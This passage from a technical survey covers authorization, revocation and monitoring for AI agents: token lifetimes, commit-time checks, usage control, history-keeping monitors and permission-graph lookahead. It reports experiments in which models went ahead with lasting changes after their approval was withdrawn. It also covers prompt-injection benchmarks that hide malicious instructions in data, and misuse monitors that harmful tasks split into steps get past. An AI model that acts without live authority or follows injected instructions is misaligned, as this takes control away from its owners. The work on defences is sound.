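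The checks took little computing time, with a median of about two milliseconds for a complete trace on an Apple M4 Max, excluding network traffic, disk storage and the provider's own work. Getting the necessary information could be harder. Zhu and Wang looked for 39 pieces of information in each of 32 public sources, which included protocols for payments and tool calls. Of the 1,248 possible entries, 1,230 were unavailable. A company would therefore have to get most of the information elsewhere, such as from each provider's own records. This isn't a criticism of payment protocols, which have little reason to describe what a purchased machine can do.

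### Joint limits tested against attacks

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) tested a related design, AgentCap, with language models and simulated attacks. An agent needs a short-lived token for every tool call. The policy engine denies the token if it would complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds in that session. It also checks where sensitive details came from. For example, an agent may pay a recipient named in the user's task, but not one who appears only in an untrusted document.

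The attacks came from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks that hide malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Together they supplied about 2,000 attacked tasks for each model.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Fall in task completion when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
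| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These figures come from one run per condition. They measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the rule against forbidden combinations contributed. The only test that isolated the rule included two forbidden combinations, and AgentCap blocked both. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also built the InjecAgent policy partly from the benchmark's own record of which tool each task needs, information a company might lack.

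Some of the remaining attacks involved only a misleading text reply, which a check on tool calls can't stop. Others exploited gaps in the policy, such as unprotected details. Policies can also be too strict. One policy required an agent to hold a second right in order to delete a customer but forbade it to hold both rights at once, so no agent could ever delete a customer. AgentCap's analysis tool found the conflict by examining the policy before deployment.

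AgentCap doesn't close the gap that Zhu and Wang identified, because it authorises the tool call but doesn't check what authority the result carries. If A were allowed to start the job at 09:40, AgentCap would pass B's reply, including the token for P, back to A. D would then be safe only if every tool that could use the token also required AgentCap's approval.

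## The case for a decision at each use, with authority that can be withdrawn

Even if every earlier safeguard fails and agent A holds a valid token for P, the database can still refuse access when A or its subagent S presents that token. Supporters of checks at each use treat earlier approvals only as evidence, and require the agent to have authority at the instant its action takes effect. An approval from 09:40 may have lapsed by 10:00, so whatever guards D should be able to check whether the approval still holds.

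### Authorization that continues during use

Traditional access control involves one decision, made when someone asks for access. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, generalised it to usage control, which combines three kinds of requirement. Authorizations depend on attributes of the user and the resource, such as A's membership of "release". Obligations are actions the user must take, such as accepting terms. Conditions concern the environment, such as the time of day.

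Usage control adds continuity and mutability. Continuity means the system keeps checking while the use lasts. According to the survey *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022), a condition may have to hold before or during use, and an obligation may have to be met before, during or after it. Mutability means attributes can change, sometimes because of the use itself. If A may read 100 records, each record it reads reduces the number it may still read.

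Suppose S starts a long export from D at 09:45, and the company allows this only while A holds "release". A single check at the start would let the export finish, whereas a usage control system would stop it at 09:50, when A loses the role. The system can do this without repeatedly checking A's role. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) explains that UCON+, a later version of the model, monitors attributes and repeats the decision when one changes.

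Park and Sandhu left delegation for later work, so their core models don't specify what S may do once A has lost the role. Usage control determines whether one use of one resource may continue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends this approach to agents and addresses the broader question of how much freedom to act the current evidence still justifies.

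### Between the check and the effect

A monitor can interrupt an export while it is running, but many of an agent's actions happen in an instant. For example, an agent may spend minutes preparing a deployment that then takes effect in one step. Continuous control of such an action consists of a single check when the action is about to take effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this commit-time authorization.

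In his opening example, an agent has approval to deploy a piece of software, and the owner withdraws the approval while the agent is still preparing. The software itself hasn't changed. The deployment service checks only that it has the expected version, so it goes ahead and reports success. Santos-Grueiro would have the service check five things as it makes the change permanent:

- a grant that is still live and names this exact action;
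- the facts on which the approval relied, such as the contents of a script;
- any steps that had to come first, such as another agent's review;
- a match between the request and the approved action in target, operation and content;
- the path by which the request arrived, since someone may have cancelled that branch of the work.

All five must hold for the same approval. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves on to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version and then withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live and version 8 is current, so a service that checks these facts separately finds nothing wrong. Yet no live approval covers a change to version 8. If J stands for an approval with its evidence and s for one of the five requirements, the rule is

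∃J ∀s: J satisfies s.

The faulty check tests only ∀s ∃J, which lets a different approval satisfy each requirement. Zhang and Zhang's ceiling has a similar rule that an action must rely on one complete lease. The action may proceed after one approval lapses if another still satisfies all five requirements.

Like Zhu and Wang's broker, the service must also check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step, so that nobody can withdraw the approval in between.

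Products in use have had faults of both kinds. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have since fixed all the reported faults. In 12 advisories, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command with different arguments. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, for example when an approved script was rewritten. The collection doesn't measure how often such faults occur, and 13 of the advisories concern OpenClaw.

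### What agents did after losing an approval

An agent that knows the rule might notice the change and stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks, each of which ended in a lasting change to a local service. The instructions permitted the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool with which it could look up the current status. The table counts tasks that the agent completed without authority when nothing stopped it:

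| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the tasks.)

The first column is partly unfair to the agents, since they could not see some of the changes. But they could have found 14 of the 36 changes by reading the right record, and most models usually went ahead even in those cases. The status tool helped little except with GPT-5.6, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. A notice helped much more if it came in time. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice happened because the model had sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice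 could arrive.

Ordinary benchmarks don't detect the problem. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, four of the models made every change after the customer's approval was no longer in effect. The official scorer still gave them full marks because it checks only the final database state.

A second experiment compared checks that don't depend on the model. One service held the approvals and another held the ticket that the agent wanted to change. Each check faced an approval withdrawn early, before any check, and one withdrawn late, after a first check had succeeded:

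| Check | Early withdrawal | Late withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
| Ticket version only | Change made | Change made |
| Both services read again before the change | Refused | Change made |
| Single-use reservation | Refused | Refused |

Each result was the same in all 15 runs. All the checks also allowed the change when the approval was valid or when a fresh approval had replaced the old one.

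In the last row, the approval service checks the approval again and issues a reservation for that exact change, which expires quickly and works once. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same step as the change. This handles the case where the two services can't share a transaction, but it can delay revocation slightly, because a reservation already issued can still be used after its approval is withdrawn. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, it can take effect at most τ + 2ε after issue. For a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that limit is 1.002 seconds.

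The result doesn't depend on CommitGate, the program Santos-Grueiro built to select the approval. When one service held both the approval and the resource, it did just as well making all the checks itself. Both versions allowed all 12 authorised actions and refused all 12 unauthorised ones. The experiment judged each action by the same rule the software used, so the perfect scores show that the software applied its rule, not that a company would write down every fact its approvals depend on.

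An agent can continue its task after a refusal if it has a permitted fallback. In a coding experiment, agents fixed a bug and then tried to publish the fix to production after their approval to do so was no longer valid. Their instructions named a test site, which had its own approval, as the fallback. Without a check on the approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. With the check, they never published to production, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to the test site instead.

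### Why a token can outlive the role behind it

In the running example, A loses "release" at 09:50 but can reach D until 10:40. The 50-minute gap comes from the way many services check tokens. The issuer signs a token that records whose rights it carries and when it expires. The receiving service verifies the signature and compares the expiry time with its clock. It can do this without contacting the issuer, so the check is fast and still works if the issuer is down. At 10:00 the signature on A's token is still genuine and the token has not expired, so D accepts it.

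If an issuer creates a token at time t with lifetime L, and the company withdraws the authority behind it at time r, the token still passes an offline check for t + L − r after the withdrawal. For A, this is 09:40 plus 60 minutes, minus 09:50, or 50 minutes. If the withdrawal came at a random moment during the hour, the average would be 30 minutes.

By default, a Microsoft access token can keep working after an administrator withdraws the user's access. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives these tokens a default lifetime of one hour, while Mohammad (2024), in *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold*, gives 60 to 90 minutes. A client gets each new access token with a refresh token, which lasts 14 days or more. If an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, existing access tokens still work for up to 90 minutes, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft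 in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Until Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing code and builds, gained a faster method of revocation, its users could also keep access for up to an hour after an administrator had disabled their accounts (Wong, 2025).

D could instead ask the issuer about the token at every use. But this fails if the issuer checks only P's rights, because those rights remain after A's role ends. Someone must also have recorded that the token depends on A's role.

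### Sending revocations to the services

Continuous access evaluation (CAE) is a compromise between an offline check and a query at every use. The service still checks tokens itself, but it also subscribes to messages about events that should end access. In Microsoft's version, services such as Exchange Online receive a message when, for instance, an administrator revokes a user's refresh tokens or the system detects increased risk. The service then rejects the client's next request and directs the client to get a new token from Entra, which can refuse. CAE works only with clients built to handle this reply. For messages between different companies' products, the OpenID Foundation publishes two standards, the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP).

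Microsoft's aim was for revocation to be instant, but its early announcement allowed for delays of up to 15 minutes while a message spreads. In return for faster revocation, Microsoft lets tokens in CAE sessions last up to 28 hours, and says that this makes applications more stable without affecting security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) is less sure that longer lifetimes are a good thing. The difference matters when a message goes missing. The table applies these figures to A's token, on the assumption that the company wants it to end with the role:

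| How D finds out | Token stops working | Access after 09:50 |
|---|---|---|
| It asks the issuer at every use | 09:50 | None |
| A message arrives after 15 minutes | 10:05 | 15 minutes |
| It never does, and the token lasts 60 minutes | 10:40 | 50 minutes |
| It never does, and the token lasts 28 hours | 13:40 the next day | 27 hours 50 minutes |

The second row also needs someone to send the message. Microsoft's examples are events that affect a whole account, but at 09:50 only a temporary role ends. The company would have to treat the end of a role as a revocation event and send it to D.

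### When a revocation is complete

An agent can also leave behind work that no longer needs its token. Suppose S puts an export of D in build service B's queue before the company stops A's task at 09:50. A's process exits, the issuer revokes the token and S acknowledges the cancellation, but B can still run the queued export.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, therefore ask what must be true before a company can regard a revocation as finished. They start from the original grant on which a task rests, which they call its root, and proceed in four steps:

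1. A central ledger retires the root, so that nobody can issue or delegate anything more under it. At the same moment it fixes the list of services to check and of messages still on their way between them.
2. Every service that could carry out an action under the root sets up a fence, a rule that rejects any later request relying on the retired grant.
3. Each service accounts for the work it holds. It must have finished or blocked every item, or moved it to another valid grant. Actions that a service accepted before its fence was up need a receipt.
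4. The services match up their messages, so that each one sent has exactly one recorded outcome.

The fourth step covers requests in transit, which separate reports can miss. S's host could report that it has nothing left to send just after the export request goes out, and B could report an empty queue just before the request arrives. Both reports would be true, but the export would still run.

The check returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the old grant can cause no further protected action, "not quiescent" means the check found live work, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing. The verdict never defaults to "quiescent", however long a service stays silent, so a service that offers no way to list or block its work can permanently prevent that verdict.

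Stopping everything S does would be simpler, but it could also interrupt work S is doing for another team. If that team's grant covers the operation by itself, S may switch to it and continue. The switch has to be explicit, because otherwise S could keep using A's authority under another name. If the operation needed both grants, it has to stop.

Zhu and Wang ran 17 scripted cases on one machine. In the cases that distinguish the mechanisms, revocation began after a worker process had scheduled an action. With cancellation alone, the worker acknowledged the request, but the protected service still accepted the action in both cases tested. Retiring the root without a fence didn't stop the action either. When Zhu and Wang retired the root and used a fence, the service rejected the action in two of two cases. It also rejected the action after a restart and when another process was using an outdated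 copy of the ledger. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified beforehand. A separately written checker produced the same result in every case and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified.

The tests support the claim that the fence is what blocks further actions, and that an acknowledged cancellation is weak evidence that they have stopped. No outside provider took part, and the actions were harmless entries in a file, so the tests don't show whether real providers would supply the necessary reports. Even a positive verdict doesn't undo earlier actions, so if S copied the customer records at 09:46, it still has them.

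### What a system must remember about grants

Even an up-to-date snapshot can lack the information needed to revoke a right correctly. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two situations. In the first, a company gives a right to agent 1, which passes it on to agent 2. In the second, the company has also given the right to agent 2 directly. In both, the same agents hold the right and the same paths of delegation connect them. When the company revokes agent 1's grant, agent 2 loses the right in the first situation and keeps it in the second. To determine whether agent 2 should keep the right, a system needs a record of who granted what to whom, not only of who can reach whom.

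The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose a right passes along a chain from the company through N agents. Anyone in the chain may also have granted it directly to someone further along. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and none of them changes who can reach whom. But each can affect who keeps the right later, because if the company removes every other grant to an agent, the agent keeps the right only if the shortcut exists. The same reachability can therefore result from 2^(N(N−1)/2) different sets of grants. For ten agents, there are 45 possible shortcuts and about 35 trillion sets of grants.

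Storing all this takes little memory, since 45 shortcuts take 45 bits. Choi and colleagues show that the memory needed for one right grows with the square of the number of agents if any agent may grant it to any other. If nobody could ever revoke a grant, one bit per agent would be enough. The practical danger is that a system discards the information because it makes no difference today. A language model could easily do this when it summarises its own history.

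Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of cases that looked the same before a revocation but needed opposite answers after it. A model solved a pair only if it got both answers right. Four models given an automatic extract of 256 tokens (short pieces of text) solved 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted service also told them the correct decision, they solved 16, 16, 16 and 15. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs with the full history and none with the extract. The two cases in each of those 32 pairs had identical extracts, so no model could have used reasoning to recover the information the extracts left out.

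In another test, the memory limit was large enough to hold the necessary records. Two models updated their own notes as grants and revocations arrived. Qwen3.6 solved 57 of 96 pairs from its notes and 94 from an exact ledger, while Gemma 4 solved 61 from its notes and 88 from the ledger. Some notes were wrong, for example because the model had kept a grant but dropped the one it depended on. In other cases the notes were good enough, but the model still answered incorrectly.

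These results support using a ledger and a check outside the model. In 128 runs where Qwen's decision was final, it attempted eight unauthorised actions and all eight took effect. In another 128 runs, a program checked each action against the ledger. Qwen was no better at judging permissions and again attempted eight unauthorised actions, but none took effect. All the cases were artificial and followed a few fixed patterns, so the scores are weak evidence of how often an agent would make such mistakes in real work.

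### Restricting one branch of a delegation

A company may have reason to distrust part of a task without wanting to revoke the whole grant. Suppose S reads a document that contains hidden instructions. Its credentials are still valid, and A may be doing other work that never touches S. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a way to restrict only the affected branch. They separate the most that an agent could do under its delegation from what it may do now:

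authority now = delegated authority ∩ what the branch's mode allows ∩ what current security reports allow.

A branch is in normal, restricted or jail mode. In jail mode, S might still be able to read approved diagnostic files but not write, publish or start further agents. As with a ceiling, the resulting authority can never exceed the original delegation.

A report about either agent can affect the other. If A turns out to be compromised, the policy can restrict S even though nothing about S has changed. If the trouble starts with S, the system rechecks only the actions of A that depend on S. A restriction can also be limited to particular operations. In one of Khan and Syed's examples, a warning about an agent higher up the chain removes a lower agent's right to write but not to read. If a report that the policy requires is missing or out of date, the system refuses the operation.

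Khan and Syed argue that their design has five properties, one of which is that restricting a branch doesn't affect unrelated branches. The properties follow almost directly from the definitions, and the paper reports no experiments. The design depends on something else to detect that S has read a malicious document, and it can't interrupt an action under way. Jail mode also restricts only requests that pass through the enforcement point, so the company needs a sandbox to contain a process that might bypass that point.

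### The price of checking every use

The main objection is that a check at every use adds delay and another thing that can fail. Santos-Grueiro's measurements suggest that the decision itself is quick. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a complete sequence of check, reservation and change, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. But he compared it with a simpler program that made the same checks and used the same reservations. An application without these checks would avoid much of the sequence.

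Competition for the same resource causes more delay. When sixteen workers tried to change the same item at once, one succeeded. Its change made the other fifteen approvals out of date, so those workers had to start again, which is safe but slow. Workers that changed different items rarely interfered with each other. On cloud machines, more than 95% of their changes went through, even when reservations lasted a tenth of a second.

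The point of failure is harder to remove. When D's guard can't reach the service that tracks approvals, it must either refuse or rely on old information. Khan and Syed choose refusal and accept that legitimate work may stop. An offline token check relies on old information, which avoids depending on the issuer but allows the 50 minutes of leftover access. Short reservations and CAE lie in between, and a company can decide how long to trust an old answer.

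Defenders reply that only consequential actions need the full check. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 tool calls in a day and each check takes 50 milliseconds. Checking every call would add 100 seconds, but if only 40 calls change anything outside the agent's workspace, checking just those would add two seconds. Santos-Grueiro's design likewise protects lasting changes such as payments, messages and deployments, but it doesn't cover information the agent has already received.

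I find the reply convincing as long as "consequential" covers some reads as well as writes. The danger in the running example is that A or S reads the customer records, which changes nothing in D. A company that checked only writes would leave that read to the offline token check, which would allow it until 10:40. Reads of sensitive data therefore need the same check as payments, and the saving is small for an agent that mostly does such reads.

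## Whether a check on one action can detect a dangerous combination

In the running example, A receives a role, starts a job, installs a database client and hands a token to a subagent. A check of any one step alone could reasonably allow it, because only the full sequence makes the customer records accessible. Supporters of attack-path graphs see this as the main weakness of runtime checks, even when every use is checked. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) lists "multi-step privilege expansion" among the attacks that checks on single actions can't stop alone. Supporters of runtime checks reply that a monitor can keep a record of what an agent has already done.

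### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor may remember every earlier step. It has no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider shows that any rule it can enforce meets three conditions:

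- Each run of the program complies or fails by itself, without comparison with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Together these conditions define a safety property. (This sense of "safety" is separate from the safety problem, which asks who could come to hold a right.) Formally, a set Γ of runs is a safety property if every run σ outside Γ has a finite beginning σ[..i] that no continuation τ can bring back into Γ:

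σ ∉ Γ implies that, for some i and every τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ.

"A must not read D" is a safety property. Every run that breaks it contains a first read of D by A, which the monitor can refuse. "Nobody waits forever for access" is not a safety property, because anyone still waiting in an unfinished run could get access later. A monitor can't enforce every safety property. For example, it can't enforce a ten-second limit on waiting, because it can't stop time from passing.

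The rule "No path from A to D may exist" covers runs that have not happened. At 09:21 A holds the role but has not used it, so a log of A's actions doesn't show whether a path exists. Two companies could have identical logs up to 09:20, even though P may read D in only one of them. A monitor that relies only on the log must treat the role request the same way in both.

The theorem still allows a monitor to enforce rules about paths. In one of Schneider's examples, the monitor keeps Lampson's access matrix in its own memory, updates it after every change, and checks whether whoever adds a right is entitled to do so. The same monitor could search the matrix after each proposed change to enforce the rule "never enter a state in which a search from A finds D". A single run can break this rule, at the moment someone adds the last edge, so the rule is a safety property. To enforce it, the monitor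 needs the current permissions and the rules for changing them, but it doesn't have to predict A's behaviour. Schneider's result therefore doesn't favour graphs over monitors, but it implies that a monitor can't enforce a rule about paths using only a record of the agent's actions.

### What memory can catch

Many dangerous combinations can be detected without a search. Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which a monitor can enforce by recording only whether a file has been read. Basin and colleagues (2012) confirm that access rules based on history are safety properties in Schneider's sense. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a similar monitor for agents that removes a fixed set of tools once the agent has read untrusted content.

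In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash (1989) formalised the rule that a financial firm's analysts may not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of a competitor. The system puts each company's files in a dataset and groups competitors' datasets into a conflict class. It also keeps a table of the files each user has opened. A user may open a file only if she has already opened one from the same company, or has opened none from that company's conflict class.

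A new analyst can therefore open any company's files first. Once she opens those of Oil Company A or Oil Company B, the system will refuse her the other's, but she may still open Bank A's. Her current clearance can't replace the table because it doesn't record what she has already opened. Brewer and Nash describe a manager who wants an analyst to take over a sick colleague's dataset. Whether that is safe depends on which files the analyst has already opened.

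A company could use the same method to stop any agent that has read customer data from publishing outside the company, even after the agent loses access to that data. Zhu and Wang's joint limit would no longer apply by then, because it covers only rights that are active at the same time.

Brewer and Nash attach the history to the person, not the program, because otherwise she could open two competitors' files through two programs. By the same reasoning, agent A and its subagents need one shared history. Information can also pass between people through a shared file. For example, one analyst might copy Oil Company A's figures into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B reads them. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash forbid a user to write to one company's files while she can read another company's undisguised information. This rule is very restrictive, because an analyst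 who works on both an oil company and a bank can write to neither company's files.

Memory of this kind takes little space. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes keeping a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken. Rules that span several agents also need a shared record. In the paper's example, an advisory agent that has seen confidential deal data delegates work to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with a company called Kyvvu.

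*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports a test of a policy engine with and without memory, in which an agent sent 500 requests, each valid by itself. The version without memory approved all 500, which was certain in advance because it can't detect repetition. The version with memory used the same scoring function and thresholds but approved only two. It began escalating requests after three actions and denying them after eleven.

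Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, had the model Qwen3-30B handle a calendar whose owner had agreed to limited sharing. Each disclosure was permissible alone, but together they could exceed the owner's limit. The combined disclosures did so in 22 of 60 runs without a guard and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose. With a guard that added up the disclosures, no run exceeded the limit, and that guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

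In each of these cases, someone had specified what the monitor should add up or which actions it should keep apart. *Sapien* (2026) shows why such a rule can also need data that appears only during the task. If a user asks for a refund to "the person who sent me money last week", a list of permitted tools has to allow payments of any amount to anyone. A tighter rule can specify the recipient only after the agent has read the transaction history.

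A language model could instead read the history and judge whether the steps are harmful together, so nobody would have to list the dangerous combinations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested such monitors on synthetic tasks, including harmful ones split into smaller steps. Monitors that judged the agent's actions could separate harmful runs from benign ones. On the split tasks, however, their first warning fell within the harmful part of the run in only 33% to 50% of harmful cases. Warnings that come at the wrong time may be useful to investigators, but they are a poor basis for refusing a particular step.

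### How AgentCap combines memory with analysis in advance

AgentCap, which requires a short-lived token for every tool call, uses memory during a session and also examines its policy before deployment. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao designed it to issue a token only if seven conditions hold:

1. The agent is not in a sandbox.
2. The policy's catalogue contains the requested capability.
3. Protected details, such as a payment's recipient, have support from a trusted source.
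4. The policy permits the purpose that the agent declares.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for all prerequisites in the same session.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens held in that session.

In the sample banking policy, an agent may send money only if it holds a token for checking the balance. The payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A separate gateway verifies it before the call reaches the bank's tool.

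The trust score depends on the agent's history. It starts at 0.8 by default. Each refused request or abnormal result multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three failures in a row lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274, so the agent loses its write permissions after the second and goes into a sandbox after the third. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. By these figures, one refusal at the start would block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal calls, even if the refusal followed an innocent mistake.

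An agent may pass a token to a subagent in the same session. The copy keeps the action a and resource r, while the call budget b, expiry time e and remaining delegation depth d obey

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

The gateway follows the chain from the subagent's token back to the one the policy engine issued and checks every signature and revocation on the way.

Before deployment, an analyzer reads the same policy that AgentCap will enforce. It examines every pair of capabilities and looks for two kinds of error: combinations that give an agent both access to sensitive data and a way to send it out, and legitimate workflows that need capabilities no agent could hold together. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the analyzer found that six of the 28 pairs were forbidden. In a banking policy with 11 capabilities, nine of the 55 pairs were forbidden. The analyzer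 found no open route for stealing data in either policy and confirmed that all six banking workflows could run.

AgentCap stopped most or all of the attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also used the benchmark to compare it with Progent, in which the model writes a policy for each task. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 76 of 97 tasks under AgentCap and 66 under Progent, whose policies often blocked details that the model hadn't foreseen. In smaller tests of single mechanisms, AgentCap issued only the four of eight capabilities that one task needed, and blocked all three malicious calls in another. It also rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or reuse it in an unrelated session. The check for forbidden combinations took less than a microsecond.

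These results support short-lived tokens and rules with memory, but they provide little evidence about combinations that nobody has listed. The policy's author has to name the groups that don't belong together. If the author names three groups, AgentCap's compiler forbids every pair among them, which can block harmless work. The analyzer reads only the policy, not the company's permission graph, so its input would not show that a job run as P can read D. If the author labelled "release" as a right to publish software, the analyzer could not flag it.

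### Looking ahead before granting a role

Lookahead finds dangerous combinations by searching the graph instead of consulting a list. Before anyone receives a new right, the monitor adds it to a copy of the current graph, continues the search from the new edge, and checks whether any newly reachable node is one the agent must not reach. It can then grant the right, refuse it or offer a narrower one.

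At 09:20 the search from A has so far found only A, its workspace and build service B. The monitor tries the request for "release" in two forms:

| Proposed grant | What A could newly reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "release" in full | "release", P and D | Do not grant in this form |
| "release" without the right to choose P | The restricted role | Grant |

The monitor gives A a copy of the role without the right to choose P. Refusing the role altogether would prevent A from doing its release work, and deleting the edge from "release" to P, or from P to D, for everybody would interfere with other accounts. At 09:40 A can still start a job under the default identity, but it gets no token for P, so neither A nor S can reach D.

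Under the ceiling described earlier, A kept the full role, and the build service had to detect at 09:40 that P was off limits. With lookahead, the service needs no special rule, because A's role no longer includes the right that the service normally checks. This works only if the permission system can issue a role with one right removed.

The monitor also needs a rule for which future steps the search should follow. If the search treated every later request as granted, it would compute the closure from the earlier section on possible futures. In the running example, A can already reach D in that closure at 09:00, so the search would raise an alarm before A had requested anything. The search can instead follow only steps that need no further grant, as long as the monitor checks every later grant in the same way. Then, if D is out of reach at the start and no grant brings it within reach, D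 stays out of reach throughout the task.

That argument fails if the graph can grow without a check. If an administrator gives the default identity access to D at 09:30, A gains a path to D without requesting anything. The monitor should examine that change too. If it can see the change but not block it, it has to respond afterwards, for example by withdrawing A's right to start jobs.

Similarly, two simultaneous grants can each look harmless in the current graph but together open a path, so the monitor must check and record each one in a single indivisible step. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the same fault in payments. When two agents transfer money from different accounts of one team, the transfers still conflict because both decisions depend on shared records, such as the team's running total.

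### Exact, over-approximate and probabilistic lookahead

An exact search refuses a grant only if some permitted sequence of steps leads to the dangerous combination. The search is fast under take-grant rules, but under more expressive rules it can take far too long for an agent waiting for its role, or never finish.

An over-approximate search always finishes, but it finds false paths. A false path in a report to a security team takes up an analyst's time, while one found at the moment of a grant leads to a refusal that interrupts the agent's task. Offering a narrower grant reduces this disruption, as it did at 09:20, but only when the agent doesn't need the right that the monitor removes.

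Probabilistic lookahead estimates how likely harm is, given how agents have behaved before. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; called Pro2Guard in an earlier version) describes a monitor that does this. Someone first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether a household robot is in the kitchen, whether the stove is on, and whether the robot has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The monitor uses recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from one state to another. It then calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold θ.

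Wang and colleagues tested a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini in a simulator. The monitor either stopped the agent or warned it in its prompt:

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if θ = 0.3 is not met | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if θ = 0.9 is not met | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if θ = 0.9 is not met | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The monitor was also tested on a simulated self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. It warned before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. At 0.5 it raised a false alarm in 75% of safe runs, and at 0.7 in all of them.

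These tests show that prediction can give useful warning of an accident, and that strict thresholds have significant drawbacks. They don't cover permissions, where rare events matter more. Suppose that, in past runs, agents with "release" chose P in one job out of 50, and one in ten of those jobs read D. If each grant leads to one job, the chance of harm per grant is 0.2%. Even a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would allow the grant. After 1,000 such grants, the chance of at least one read of D would be about 86%.

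The figure of one in 50 reflects past behavior, so it no longer applies if an attacker uses hidden instructions to make A choose P. ProbGuard assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that missing facts about the agent's history can bias its estimates. They learned each model from 30 runs, although a formal guarantee would need at least 185 for driving and 530 for household tasks. An over-approximate search is therefore the safer basis for deciding on access to D. A probability could still help a team decide which of its refusals to review first.

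### Harm that no single run reveals

A check can miss some harmful patterns even if it remembers past actions and looks ahead to possible future ones. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that is allowed to share when its user is free, but not why she is busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers ten o'clock. In another, the same slot holds a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers eleven. Both offers are permissible, and only comparing the two runs shows that the hidden reason may have influenced the answer.

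By Schneider's first condition, a monitor that checks runs one at a time can't enforce a rule against a dangerous combination of runs. Pandey and colleagues prove that such a monitor detects none of these violations if it never raises a false alarm, because each run complies by itself. They also asked nine language models to judge the steps one at a time. Eight never blocked the pair of runs in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it in three. When shown both runs together, eight models detected the problem in all 30 trials, and the other detected it in 17.

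A permission graph doesn't help here, because the assistant needs the calendar for its work and gains no new right. The company could prevent the leak by giving the assistant only a list of free and busy times, but the assistant could then no longer give useful advice that depends on knowing why someone is busy.

### A test of lookahead

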